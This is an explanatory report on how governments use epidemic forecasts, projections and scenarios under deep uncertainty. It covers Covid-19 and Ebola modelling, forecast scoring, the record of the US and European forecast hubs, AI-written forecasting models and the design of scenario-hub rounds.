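# Scenario modelling and short-term forecasting in government decisions under deep uncertainty

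## What forecasts, projections and scenarios each claim

Governments use models to plan for epidemics, energy shocks and climate change. The resulting advice takes two broad forms, which can look identical on a chart. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, with its uncertainty. A scenario is a stated set of future conditions, such as a new restriction or a more contagious virus, from which modellers work out what would follow.

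A health minister may have to decide, some weeks into an epidemic of a new virus, whether to pay for more hospital capacity. Having too little can be disastrous. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026) concluded that the country's healthcare systems "came close to collapse" in the pandemic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patients with the virus fill 500 beds, that this number has been doubling every two weeks, and that hospitals can staff 1,500 beds. One adviser estimates that demand in four weeks will probably be near 1,700 beds, with a 95% chance of falling between 1,100 and 2,400. This estimate allows for the possibility that people grow cautious or the government steps in. A second adviser presents two curves that run through the winter. If nobody changes behaviour, demand reaches 2,000 beds in week four and keeps climbing. If the government limits gatherings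 from Monday, demand peaks at 1,300 beds in week four and then falls.

British ministers have faced a similar pair of model outputs. Government slides of 31 October 2020, which drew on work by the advisory modelling group SPI-M (2020), showed winter scenarios for deaths in England, with a warning in capitals that these were not predictions or forecasts. Other slides showed six-week curves for hospital admissions, which the modellers called projections, and a chart comparing bed demand with the first wave's peak.

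### Three terms, and what would count against each

The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson wrote in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that forecasting answers "what will" questions and scenario modelling answers "what if" questions. A forecaster therefore has to allow for everything that might change the outcome, including policy and public behaviour, and include all of that uncertainty in the stated range.

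A projection is the output of a model under stated assumptions, often that current trends continue. For the minister, the projection is that 500 beds now will become 1,000 in two weeks and 2,000 in four if the number keeps doubling every two weeks. SPI-M-O, the operational arm of SPI-M, warned in its *Medium-term projections explainer* (2020) that its curves left out future policy, changes in behaviour and seasonal effects.

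Marc Baguelin of Imperial College London, whose talk appears in the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, distinguished scenarios from projections by how they treat a model's parameters, the numbers that govern how fast infection spreads or how many people fall ill. A projection leaves the parameters unchanged, whereas a scenario modeller deliberately changes them, for example to represent poor but still plausible compliance with restrictions.

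These differences matter most when the outcome doesn't match the numbers. If demand in week four is 2,600 beds, the first adviser's forecast has missed. A single miss proves little, since a 95% range should miss one time in twenty, but a long run of misses shows that the forecaster's probabilities are wrong. The projection of 2,000 is wrong only if the doubling time held and demand still wasn't 2,000. If people stayed at home and the doubling stopped, the calculation is still correct, although the minister may fairly complain that the assumption was never likely.

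Scenarios are harder to fault. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, give the example of an airline that projects its earnings for a 2% and a 5% rise in travel and then sees a rise of 3%. Its earnings will differ from both projections, for two possible reasons. The world departed from the assumed conditions, which Howerton and Lessler call scenario deviation, or the model would have erred even under those conditions, which they call model miscalibration. They argue that miscalibration is the error that matters for decisions. For a scenario with conditions x it is

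error(x) = outcome the model gives under x − outcome the world would have produced under x

and nobody can observe the last term unless x actually happened. A sound model can thus look foolish because events took another course, and a bad one can shelter behind conditions that nobody met.

The same gap affects what-if claims about the past. A Covid-19 Inquiry summary said modelling had "established" that a lockdown a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths in England by 48%, or about 23,000. After the statistics regulator objected, the Inquiry's secretary, Ben Connah, accepted in a 2026 letter (*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*) that the word was too definitive, but stood by the wider finding that an earlier lockdown would have saved many lives. The Inquiry had itself found that ministers failed to grasp how forecasts differ from scenario modelling, as GB News pointed out in *Covid inquiry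 under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*.

### Where the line blurs

Every model output depends on some assumption about behaviour, policy or the virus, so every forecast is in a sense conditional. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, see "no bright line" between forecasting and scenario modelling. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024), in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, distinguish forecasters, who include their doubt about an assumption in the forecast's range, from scenario modellers, who vary the assumption explicitly.

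It follows that scenarios can add up to a forecast. If the scenarios between them cover the important uncertainties, and someone can say how likely each one is, then

P(y) = w₁P(y | x₁) + w₂P(y | x₂) + …

where y is the outcome, each x is a scenario, and each w is the probability that its conditions come about. The minister's two curves stand at 2,000 and 1,300 beds in week four. With a 40% chance that the government limits gatherings, their weighted average is 1,720, close to the first adviser's central figure. The average hides something, though. On these curves, demand near 1,720 is not what either policy leads to, and a minister about to choose the policy would rather see the two numbers apart.

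Labels don't reliably show which kind of advice is being given. SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections* (October 2021) opened by stating that they were not forecasts or predictions, yet Ferguson's statement gives SPI-M-O's projections as an example of formal forecasting. The survey *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (2022) uses "forecast" for both projections, which cover several scenarios, and predictions, which cover the most likely one. According to *Mathematical modelling for pandemic preparedness in Canada*, Canada's public health agency published forecasts with short scenarios attached to show what might happen if the authorities tightened or relaxed their measures. Brown and Luttinen (2025) note in *Anticipating the Future* that demographers still debate whether population projections count as forecasts.

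Even a projection of current trends can be out of date on the day it appears. England relaxed its restrictions on 17 May 2021, but infections take two to three weeks to show up fully in hospital figures. The curves in SPI-M-O's *Medium-Term Projections* (2021) of 26 May therefore could not reflect the change, and the modellers told readers to treat them as a picture of what might have happened without it. Readers are safer judging a model's output by what the modellers held fixed, and by whether the range includes the chance that it will change, than by its title.

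### Deep uncertainty

Combining scenarios into a forecast requires weights, and sometimes nobody can supply them. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research institute that developed some of the main methods in this field, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

1. the right conceptual model of how the main forces in a system relate to each other;
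2. the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters;
3. how to weigh and value the possible outcomes.

Under ordinary risk, unlike deep uncertainty, people know the probabilities. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar distinction in 1921. A casino does not know where a roulette ball will land, but it knows the odds exactly. A hospital manager with thirty years of influenza records is in a fairly similar position when planning for a normal winter.

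A minister facing a new virus has to deal with much deeper uncertainty. Experts may disagree about how people will react to rising deaths, which is a dispute about the model. They may also have no good basis for putting odds on the disease's severity. Ferguson's statement explains that estimates of a novel pathogen's severity, incubation period and capacity to spread all start out very uncertain because there are no earlier outbreaks to learn from. The public may also disagree about how many weeks of lost schooling a given number of lives is worth. More data will narrow the first two gaps, often quickly, but hospital data will not settle the public's disagreement over schooling and lives.

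RAND blames "predict-then-act" planning for overconfidence and instead recommends robust decision making, which means looking for policies that do tolerably well across many futures. RAND is promoting its own methods here, and its criticism is stronger for some questions than for others. In the same epidemic, modellers may be able to forecast next week's bed count quite well but not next winter's.

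### Why forecasts look weeks ahead and scenarios much further

Small errors in an estimated growth rate compound over time. Suppose the minister's advisers think the doubling time is 14 days when it is actually 12. After four weeks, the 500 beds have become about 2,500 instead of the expected 2,000, an error that a sensible range would cover. After twelve weeks of unchanged growth, the figure would be 64,000 instead of the expected 32,000. Neither would ever occur, since people would change their behaviour or the virus would run short of people to infect. This makes forecasting harder still, because the outcome at twelve weeks depends mostly on when and how sharply growth slows, and the current data contain little information about that.

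The first few weeks are also easier to forecast because many of the people who will need a hospital bed in the next fortnight are already infected. Later admissions depend on how people and governments act and how the virus changes. Ferguson's statement gives a few weeks as the usual limit for epidemic forecasts, and compares epidemics to the weather in this respect.

Scenario modellers can look further ahead than forecasters because they assume what they cannot predict, so their results hold only as long as those assumptions do. Lipsitch, Bassett and colleagues (2023), in *Infectious disease surveillance needs for the United States*, put forecasts on a scale of days to weeks and scenario models on one of months to years. Climate scenarios run for decades. The international climate projections that Runge and colleagues describe start from assumed paths of carbon emissions, and the modellers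 did not estimate how likely each path was.

Scenarios usually look further ahead than forecasts, but the time horizon does not define the difference between them. Brown and Luttinen describe food-security scenarios that look only four months ahead and seasonal weather forecasts that extend to two years.

Whether the minister can rely on a forecast depends largely on how long the new capacity takes to arrive. Reopening a closed ward might take two weeks, which a forecast can cover. Training intensive-care nurses takes many months, so that decision has to rest on scenarios, however good the forecasts are.

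### Warnings that defeat themselves

In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated how far Ebola might spread in West Africa. The region had reported 3,685 cases by the end of August, according to the report by Meltzer, Knust and colleagues, and in Liberia and Sierra Leone the count was doubling about every 20 days. At that pace, a count doubles seven times in twenty weeks, a 128-fold increase. CDC's *Questions and Answers* put the total for the two countries at about 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015 if nothing changed, or 1.4 million after a correction for unreported cases. CDC said the epidemic would stop if about 70% of patients received care in treatment units, or in other settings that reduced transmission, and if burials were safe. Martin Meltzer, the report's lead author, later summed up the message for Yasmin, in *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted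 by Disease Models*, as "if we don't do something, this is what will happen."

Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid partly because of these estimates, and that ten countries had given about $2.2 billion by March 2015. The epidemic in West Africa ended with a little over 28,000 cases, so as a forecast, 1.4 million was far too high. In *Ebola*, a letter to *Nature*, Rivers (2014) replied that critics had misunderstood the purpose of such models, and that case counts below the modelled baseline were an early sign that the response was having an effect.

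That defence is right about the logic, but it probably does not account for the whole gap. Chretien reviewed 66 studies in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* and found that most forecasts were too high. Many of the models left out the fact that frightened people change their habits and that Ebola tends to spread in clusters, both of which slow an outbreak even without foreign help. If families would have changed how they nursed the sick and buried the dead anyway, "nothing changes" was never a likely future, and comparing the outcome with it overstates what the aid achieved. Meltzer and colleagues were also assessing their own agency's work.

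The Ebola warning illustrates a general problem with forecasting something that the reader of the forecast controls. Imagine that the first adviser feels sure the minister will limit gatherings, and so forecasts demand for 1,300 beds. The minister sees that 1,500 are available and decides that no limits are necessary, and demand rises to 2,000. Had the adviser forecast 2,000, the minister would have limited gatherings and the forecast would have been wrong. Modellers avoid this problem by assuming each policy option in turn and reporting what follows from it. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski, who contributed to some forty reports for SPI-M-O, makes the point with poker in *Why do people assume all models are forecasts?* He writes that a player deciding whether to call a bet wants to know the odds of winning the hand, and has no use for a prediction that the player will fold.

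Ministers can still use a forecast to plan hospital beds, because adding beds does little to change how many people catch the virus. A forecast is risky to rely on when deciding on restrictions, because restrictions can change the number of infections and so make the forecast wrong.

### Two traditions

Forecasting developed around events that forecasters could not affect. Statisticians refined their methods on games of chance such as roulette, as Kucharski notes, and meteorologists refined theirs on the weather. Robert FitzRoy, the naval officer who founded what became Britain's Met Office, began issuing public weather forecasts in 1861. Lewis Fry Richardson published a scheme for calculating the weather from the equations of physics in 1922, and in 1950 an American-led team ran the first forecasts of that kind on an electronic computer. That same year, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau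 proposed a score for forecasts stated as probabilities. Weather is well suited to scoring because a forecaster can check each day's prediction the next day and collect hundreds of results in a year.

Scenario planning was developed for problems with no record of similar events from which to calculate odds. At RAND in the 1950s, the strategist Herman Kahn wrote out sequences of events by which a nuclear war might begin and unfold. Nuclear powers had never fought each other, and the outcome depended on the choices of the leaders Kahn hoped to influence. Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. By 1972 his team was presenting managers with futures in which oil producers held back supply and prices jumped, and the oil shock came in the autumn of 1973. This made scenario planning famous, though one success is weak evidence that a method works. Runge and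 colleagues cite an influential book that criticised the field for lacking proof of its effectiveness, and a later review that found the evidence was growing but the field was still fragmented.

Epidemic modelling has drawn on both traditions. It began with a what-if question in the eighteenth century, when the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli modelled how much a population would gain from inoculation against smallpox. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American researchers set up a separate organisation for each kind of advice. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, formed in April 2020, collected predictions for one to four weeks ahead, and the Scenario Modeling Hub followed in December with projections that ran for months.

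## How short-term forecasts are built, scored and how they have done

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked each participating team to predict how many cases, hospital admissions or deaths each state would report in the coming weeks, and to say how uncertain its predictions were. By May 2022 the hub held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The models differed a great deal, but short-term forecasters usually follow the same steps. They adjust the latest counts for reports that have yet to arrive, estimate the current trend, and project it forward with a range of uncertainty. A hub or an agency then combines the results of several models.

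### Correcting the latest counts

Hospitals and laboratories report late, so the last few days on an epidemic chart tend to look too low. Suppose hospitals have so far reported 120 of the patients they admitted yesterday. If about 60% of admissions normally reach the health agency within a day, the forecaster estimates

true count ≈ reports so far ÷ usual share reported by now = 120 ÷ 0.6 = 200

Without this correction, which statisticians call nowcasting, a growing epidemic can appear to be shrinking. The corrected figure is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how many reports have arrived. If 50% of the reports had arrived, hospitals admitted 240 people, and if 70% had arrived, they admitted about 171. Careful forecasters include this uncertainty in the forecast. The method also assumes that reporting delays stay roughly the same, but they often change over holidays.

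Data corrections can be large. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, examined weekly US Covid-19 hospital admissions by state in the 2024–25 season. In 18% of cases, the latest figure available to forecasters later changed by more than a quarter.

Data can contain errors besides ordinary delays. In mid-February 2021, Ohio's data showed a huge spike in deaths, and a week later the same deaths had been moved to earlier dates. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) shows that, in the meantime, different models' forecasts for Ohio differed by orders of magnitude.

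Forecasters also have to choose which count to follow. Lipsitch and colleagues explain that the link between reported cases and actual infections shifts with the supply of tests, the reporting rules and people's reasons for getting tested. American analysts therefore came to rely more on hospital admissions and deaths, which track infections more consistently but arrive later. Testing a random sample of the population avoids the problem, though only the UK and Luxembourg did this on a large scale. Wastewater can give early warning of a rise, but the amount of virus in a sewer is hard to convert into a number of infected people.

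### Extending the trend

While each infected person infects more than one other and nothing else changes, an epidemic grows in proportion to its size:

y(t) = y₀ × e^(rt)

Here y₀ is today's count, t is the number of days ahead and r is the daily growth rate. The logarithm of y rises in a straight line with slope r, so the simplest way to estimate r is to fit a line to the logarithms of the last two or three weeks of corrected counts. Using more weeks makes the estimate more stable but slower to reflect a change in growth.

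Suppose the corrected count is 200 admissions a day and the fitted growth rate is 5% a day, with a 95% range of 3% to 7%. The formula gives the following results for those three rates.

| Horizon | Central estimate | 95% range | Upper end ÷ lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 403 | 304 to 533 | 1.75 |
| 56 days | 3,290 | 1,070 to 10,080 | 9.4 |

A hospital could plan around the range in the first row, but the range in the second is almost useless, although both rest on the same data. The ratio between the ends of the range is e^(0.04t), where t is the forecast horizon, so making the horizon four times as long raises the ratio to the fourth power.

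Even the wide range is too narrow for a forecast, because it covers three possible growth rates but assumes that each stays constant for eight weeks. If people became more careful and the growth rate fell steadily from 5% a day to zero after four weeks, then kept falling at the same pace, there would be about 338 admissions a day after 14 days, well inside the range. After 56 days there would be 200, the same as at the start and less than a fifth of the range's lower end.

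The table therefore gives a projection. To turn it into a forecast, the forecaster has to let the future growth rate vary. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* divides forecasting methods into mechanistic models, which represent how infection passes between people, statistical and machine-learning models, which use patterns in past data, and hybrids of the two. In a mechanistic model, growth slows as fewer people are left to infect. A statistical modeller may instead measure how much growth rates have changed over similar periods in the past and widen the forecast range to match.

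The hub asked teams for forecasts in this full sense, which it called "unconditional". But most models depended on some assumption about the coming weeks, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) report in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*. Only seven of the 28 models they evaluated explicitly assumed that social distancing or other behaviour would change.

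### Combining models

Combining models into an ensemble protects users from relying on one that happens to be wrong. The simplest ensemble takes the mean of the models' predictions, but one extreme result can distort it. If three models predict 380, 410 and 2,000 admissions, the mean is 930, which is far from all three predictions, while the median is 410. The US hub switched from means to medians in July 2020, after receiving some erratic forecasts. It used medians for the whole forecast range as well as the central estimate, taking the median of the models' lower ends, the median of their upper ends, and likewise for the points in between.

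Giving more weight to models with a better record improved forecasts of deaths between May 2021 and March 2022 but made forecasts of cases worse. Ray and colleagues found this by weighting the ten best models according to their scores over the previous twelve weeks, using data as they stood at the time of each forecast.

In July 2021, during the Delta wave, one model in the hub, Karlen-pypm, was alone in predicting rapid growth in cases, and it had by far the best scores. A few weeks later it was still predicting growth as the wave faded, and its scores were the worst. The weighted ensemble had been giving it more weight just as its forecasts began to fail. Much the same happened with another model in the Omicron wave that winter. A model that predicts growth will score well while cases are rising, whether or not it can predict when the rise will end.

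### Scoring a range

A forecaster who gives only a central number can be scored by how far it falls from the outcome. A prediction interval, the range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, needs a different score. Checking whether it contained the outcome is not enough, since a range from zero to a billion always would. The interval score therefore adds a penalty for missing to the width of the range:

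S(α) = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0)

where l and u are the lower and upper ends, y is the outcome, and α is the share of outcomes that the range ought to miss. For a 95% range α is 0.05, so every unit by which the outcome lies outside the range costs 40 points. Lower scores are better.

The 14-day forecast above ran from 304 to 533, a width of 229. If hospitals admit 400 people that day, the forecast scores 229. If they admit 600, which is 67 above the upper end, it scores 229 + 40 × 67 = 2,909.

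A less certain rival gives a range of 250 to 650 and scores 400 either way. Which forecast is better depends on how often the outcome is as high as 600. If that happens one time in twenty and the outcome is otherwise inside both ranges, the narrower forecast is better, with an average score of 363. If it happens one time in five, the narrower forecast's average rises to 765, much worse than the rival's 400.

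Because of the factor 2/α, forecasters can expect their best score when they report the range they actually believe. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. Lowering the upper end of a 95% range by one admission takes one point off the penalty for width but adds 40 points whenever the outcome is higher. The two effects balance on average when the chance of a higher outcome is one in forty, or 2.5%, which is the chance that the upper end of a 95% range should leave above it.

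Hub teams submitted several ranges for each prediction, along with a median. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out how to score forecasts in this form. The weighted interval score combines the median m and K ranges in a single number:

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × S(αₖ)] ÷ (K + ½)

The forecast above scores about 4.8 if the outcome is 400 and 114 if it is 600, using only the median of 403 and the 95% range. The US hub used a median and eleven ranges for deaths.

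The score is in the same units as the forecast, so scores are usually higher for California than for Vermont, and higher in a winter wave than in a quiet June. Evaluators therefore divide a model's score by the score of a simple baseline, after adjusting for any forecasts the team did not submit. The US hub's baseline repeats the latest weekly count and bases its range on the size of past week-to-week changes. A relative score of 0.8 means 20% less error than the baseline, and a score above 1 means more error than assuming no change.

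These scores do not depend on what the forecast is for. An error of 67 admissions has the same effect on the score whether hospitals have a thousand spare beds or none. *When are predictions useful?* (Marshall, Parker and Gardner, 2024) proposes a variant with a threshold for usefulness that depends on the decision.

### The record on deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of weekly Covid-19 deaths one to four weeks ahead. Their evaluation covered 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. Twenty-eight models, including the ensemble and the baseline, had enough submissions to compare. The table gives results for six of them across the 50 US states.

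| Model | Outcomes inside 50% range | Outcomes inside 95% range | Relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.75 |
| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |
| epiforecasts-ensemble1 | 46% | 87% | 3.17 |

The ensemble had 39% less error than the baseline, and its 95% ranges contained the outcome 90% of the time, which is close to well calibrated. Most models were overconfident. A badly calibrated model can still score fairly well. USC-SI_kJalpha's 95% ranges missed almost half the outcomes, but it beat the baseline comfortably because its central estimates were good. The best model for a central estimate may therefore not be the best one for a safe upper limit.

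The best single model was almost as accurate as the ensemble, but nobody could have known in April 2020 which model that would be. The best performers differed from one phase of the pandemic to the next, and ten of the 28 models, including the baseline, did no better than the baseline. The ensemble produced the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was in the top half for more than three-quarters of its forecasts and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. An official who has to pick a source in advance and stick with it would value that consistency more than an occasional excellent forecast.

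Forecasts became less accurate as the horizon grew, with about 76% more error at four weeks than at one. The baseline, which assumed no change, deteriorated even faster. Its average score worsened from 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four, while the best model's worsened from 24.9 to 39.9. The best model's advantage over the baseline therefore grew from about 30% to 43%. Only two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their error at 20 weeks was 2.9 to 4 times their error at one week. Most of the increase came from forecasts that were too low, which suggests that the models gave too little weight to the chance of another wave.

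According to Ray and colleagues, CDC limited the ensemble's forecasts to four weeks ahead so that they would be useful to health officials and still reasonably reliable.

The averages hide the failures that matter most to a government. Cramer and colleagues examined periods of rapid change in four waves and found that forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained at least 95%, but only because the ranges were very wide.

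Judging forecasters only on weeks when the trend turned would favour a model that predicts a dramatic change every week, even though it would raise false alarms the rest of the time. The paper makes this point, and nobody has found an easy way to reward accuracy both at turning points and in other weeks with a single score.

### Why cases were harder to forecast

Forecasts of cases turned out to be much less reliable than forecasts of deaths, though they should be more useful because people test positive well before they die. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated about 9.7 million forecasts for counties, states and the country as a whole, made between July 2020 and December 2021. At state level, only seven of 22 teams beat the baseline. No team's 50% ranges contained the outcome more than 36% of the time at any geographic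 scale.

Forecasts did worst when cases were changing fastest. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, fewer than half of outcomes fell inside the 95% ranges. In November 2020, fewer than half fell inside the ensemble's 95% ranges even one week ahead. CDC stopped publishing case forecasts in December 2021. The last set, posted as Omicron took off, had the ensemble's worst scores of the whole period, and in most places reported cases were outside the 95% range at every horizon.

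When cases were rising or falling, the baseline beat most teams because its ranges were wider, even though it always predicts a flat line. The teams' models often had the direction right but still scored worse because their ranges for how fast cases would rise were too narrow. At such times, an adviser who says that cases will rise but can't say by how much may be giving better advice than one who relays a model's narrow range.

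Lopez and colleagues attribute much of the difference between case and death forecasts to the fact that cases appear in the data before deaths. Death forecasters can use recent cases, many of which have not yet ended in recovery or death, but case forecasters have no comparable early signal. Data from internet searches, medical claims and online surveys have improved case forecasts only modestly, and the evidence on wastewater is mixed.

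Extra data did not guarantee better forecasts of deaths either. Three of the seven most accurate individual models in Cramer and colleagues' evaluation used no data beyond standard counts of cases, admissions and deaths.

The quantities that modellers forecast best, such as deaths, are the last to respond to changes in transmission. A reliable forecast of deaths therefore mostly reflects infections that no new policy can prevent. It can help governments plan staffing and supplies, but a government that waits for it before acting on transmission will act late. Lopez and colleagues recommend using case forecasts only alongside other indicators, such as admissions and estimates of the current rate of spread.

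### The European record

European results are similar, though one early test gave weaker support for ensembles. The European hub began collecting forecasts for 32 countries in February 2021. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) found that the hub's ensemble did better than most of the models in it.

Two studies in Germany and Poland are especially useful because the researchers registered their plans before the results were in, so they had less room to choose a flattering comparison afterwards. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* covered ten weeks from October to December 2020, when both countries were tightening restrictions. The thirteen participating teams' forecasts differed widely. The ensembles did well, particularly on calibration, but did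 not clearly beat the best individual models.

From January to April 2021, restrictions in Germany and Poland were fairly stable, which made forecasting easier. According to *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, many of the 15 models beat a simple baseline up to four weeks ahead, and the ensembles did very well. But the models were poor at predicting the rebound in March, when the more contagious Alpha variant took over. Such a change is hard to foresee from total case numbers, because a new variant can spread quickly for weeks while the older one declines and the total barely moves.

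### AI-written models and the latest seasons

The hubs continued after the pandemic emergency and were used to test artificial intelligence. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a large language model writes the forecasting programs. The system runs each program on past data, scores it, and has the language model rewrite the code to improve the score. A search procedure chooses which version to develop next, and can return to an older one when a series of changes stops helping.

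Aygün and colleagues tested the system on US Covid-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season. Their forecasts covered 52 states and territories, for the current week and the next three. For each period, the system picked a program based on the previous six weeks. Its average weighted interval score was 26, about 11% better than the hub ensemble's 29.

The team also had the system copy, combine and invent forecasting methods, and reported that 14 of the resulting models beat the hub's ensemble. The comparison covered forecasts from only three weekly dates, so it is weak evidence of how the 14 would do over a season. Most of them were hybrids of two existing methods, and the successful hybrids often started from historical averages or a simple extension of recent trends.

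Bracher and Funk, who had both worked on evaluations of the US hub, then found a flaw in the season-long comparison. Aygün and colleagues had used data available in May 2025, after the season's revisions, while the hub's teams had worked with the figures available each week. In the earlier example, the hub's teams would have started from the 120 reported admissions, and Google's program from the true 200.

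To see how much this mattered, Bracher and Funk sorted the forecasts by how far the latest count was later revised. Google's forecasts and the hub's ensemble had the same average score where the count changed by 1% or less, but Google's had 31% less error where it changed by more than a quarter. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week, those with the largest revisions, accounted for a fifth of Google's total advantage. Forecasts made on 28 December 2024, during the holidays, accounted for 28% of it. Bracher and Funk concluded that revised data explained nearly all of the gain. They still found it impressive that Google matched the ensemble, which combines the work of many expert teams.

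The next season was a fair test because Google submitted its forecasts in real time. It also changed its method, combining several machine-written models instead of choosing one. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report that this ensemble consistently matched or beat the hub ensembles for influenza, Covid-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of serious chest infections in babies and older people. Bracher and Funk confirm that Google's ensemble ranked first for all three diseases.

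CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) reviewed the influenza forecasts that academic, industry and government teams submitted each week that season. Google's model was the best at forecasting flu admissions, according to *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* (Shamsi, 2026), which cited CDC's announcement.

By 2026, AI-written models had caught up with the best human-built ensembles and, in at least one season, overtaken them. Rankings can change a good deal from year to year, as Bracher and Funk point out, so one season is not enough to show how large the lead is. In an emergency, speed may be more valuable than a few per cent of accuracy. Aygün and colleagues say their system can explore a set of ideas in hours or days rather than weeks or months.

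General-purpose forecasting models have also become competitive. *Chronos-2* (2026) compared the Chronos-2 model, which had no special training for the task, with the ensemble from RespiCast, the European forecasting hub for respiratory diseases. The model was competitive with the ensemble at short horizons and better at longer ones, especially for acute respiratory infections. It used only past data on each disease and did not model how infection spreads.

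Turning points remain harder to predict. In October 2026 CDC presented a new tool that predicts flu peaks up to three weeks ahead, according to WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026). If it does so reliably, it will address the worst weakness of the Covid-19 forecasts. But the United States has only one main flu season a year, so it will take several years to test the tool on even a handful of peaks in each state.

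### What a short record can show about the next crisis

The number of forecasts in these evaluations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Lopez and colleagues scored millions of them, but cases in neighbouring counties tend to rise and fall together, and a team that misjudges a new variant will be wrong in dozens of states for several weeks in a row. Governments are most concerned with how forecasts do when a wave begins or ends, and the evidence on that comes from only a few national waves.

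A forecaster can do well in a small number of tests by luck. If a forecaster's 95% ranges really contain only 80% of outcomes, they would still contain the outcome in all of ten independent tests about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). In most countries, the whole Covid-19 pandemic provided fewer than ten independent tests of forecasts of a major turning point.

It is also hard to tell from the record why some models did better, because teams joined, left and changed their methods. The team behind LNQ-ens1, the most accurate model for forecasting US cases, stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so no one knows how well the model would have predicted that wave. The team combined three machine-learning models and set the weights by hand each week. Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether its success came from the models, the data or the people choosing the weights.

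Some findings will probably hold in another epidemic, because ensembles had already outperformed single models for influenza, Ebola and dengue, as Cramer and colleagues note, and forecasters of other diseases had also been overconfident. A health agency can reasonably plan to combine models and to assume that demand may well exceed the top of a 95% range while a wave is growing. It is much less clear how much wider the range should be, because the shortfall differed greatly between cases and deaths and from one wave to another.

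The success of AI-written models in the 2025–26 season may be a poor guide to how well they would forecast a new pathogen. Influenza, Covid-19 and RSV all had earlier seasons by then, and historical averages, which a new virus lacks, were an important part of the best hybrids in Google's earlier work. The RSV results are the most relevant because Martinson and colleagues' system had few past data to work with, but doctors had known about the virus and its winter peaks for decades.

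The largest gap is at the start of the pandemic. Cramer and colleagues' evaluation starts in late April 2020, when deaths in the first American wave were already falling and teams were submitting forecasts from only four models. The evaluation of case forecasts starts three months later. By then governments had closed schools, ordered people to stay at home and begun to reopen. A minister in the third week of a new epidemic would be relying on forecasts from a stage that neither evaluation covers, made with less data and fewer models than the forecasts that were evaluated.

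## How a scenario exercise is built

In late summer 2021, US health officials expected to decide soon whether to offer Covid-19 vaccines to children aged 5 to 11. They needed to compare a winter with vaccination in this age group to one without it. A four-week forecast could not help them much because vaccination would begin in November at the earliest. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub designed its ninth round of projections around this choice, mainly for the committee that advises CDC on vaccines.

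The hub was set up because earlier modelling had been hard to compare. In *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*, Loo, Howerton and colleagues (2023) write that during the first wave, teams studied different interventions under different assumptions, so governments decided on lockdowns without any collective modelling evidence. From December 2020, the hub gave every team the same questions.

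### One decision, one unknown, four scenarios

A coordinating group of 8 to 15 researchers drafts the scenarios for each round and revises them with the modelling teams and health officials, usually over one to three weeks. Nearly every round has had the same layout. The designers choose two factors, which they call axes, and give each one two levels. Combining them produces four scenarios. Borchering, Mullany and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of SARS-CoV-2 vaccination of children ages 5–11 years*, set out the design of Round 9:

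| | Same mix of variants all winter | A variant 50% more transmissible appears |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 5–11 vaccinated from 1 November | Scenario A | Scenario C |
| No vaccination under 12 | Scenario B | Scenario D |

The designers also specified that the new variant would make up 1% of circulating viruses on 15 November, and that children in each state would be vaccinated as quickly as 12- to 17-year-olds there had been since May. They left out booster doses so that any difference between the rows would come from vaccinating children. They let each team make its own assumptions about seasonal effects, restrictions and how quickly immunity fades, so that the spread of results would reflect scientific uncertainty about them.

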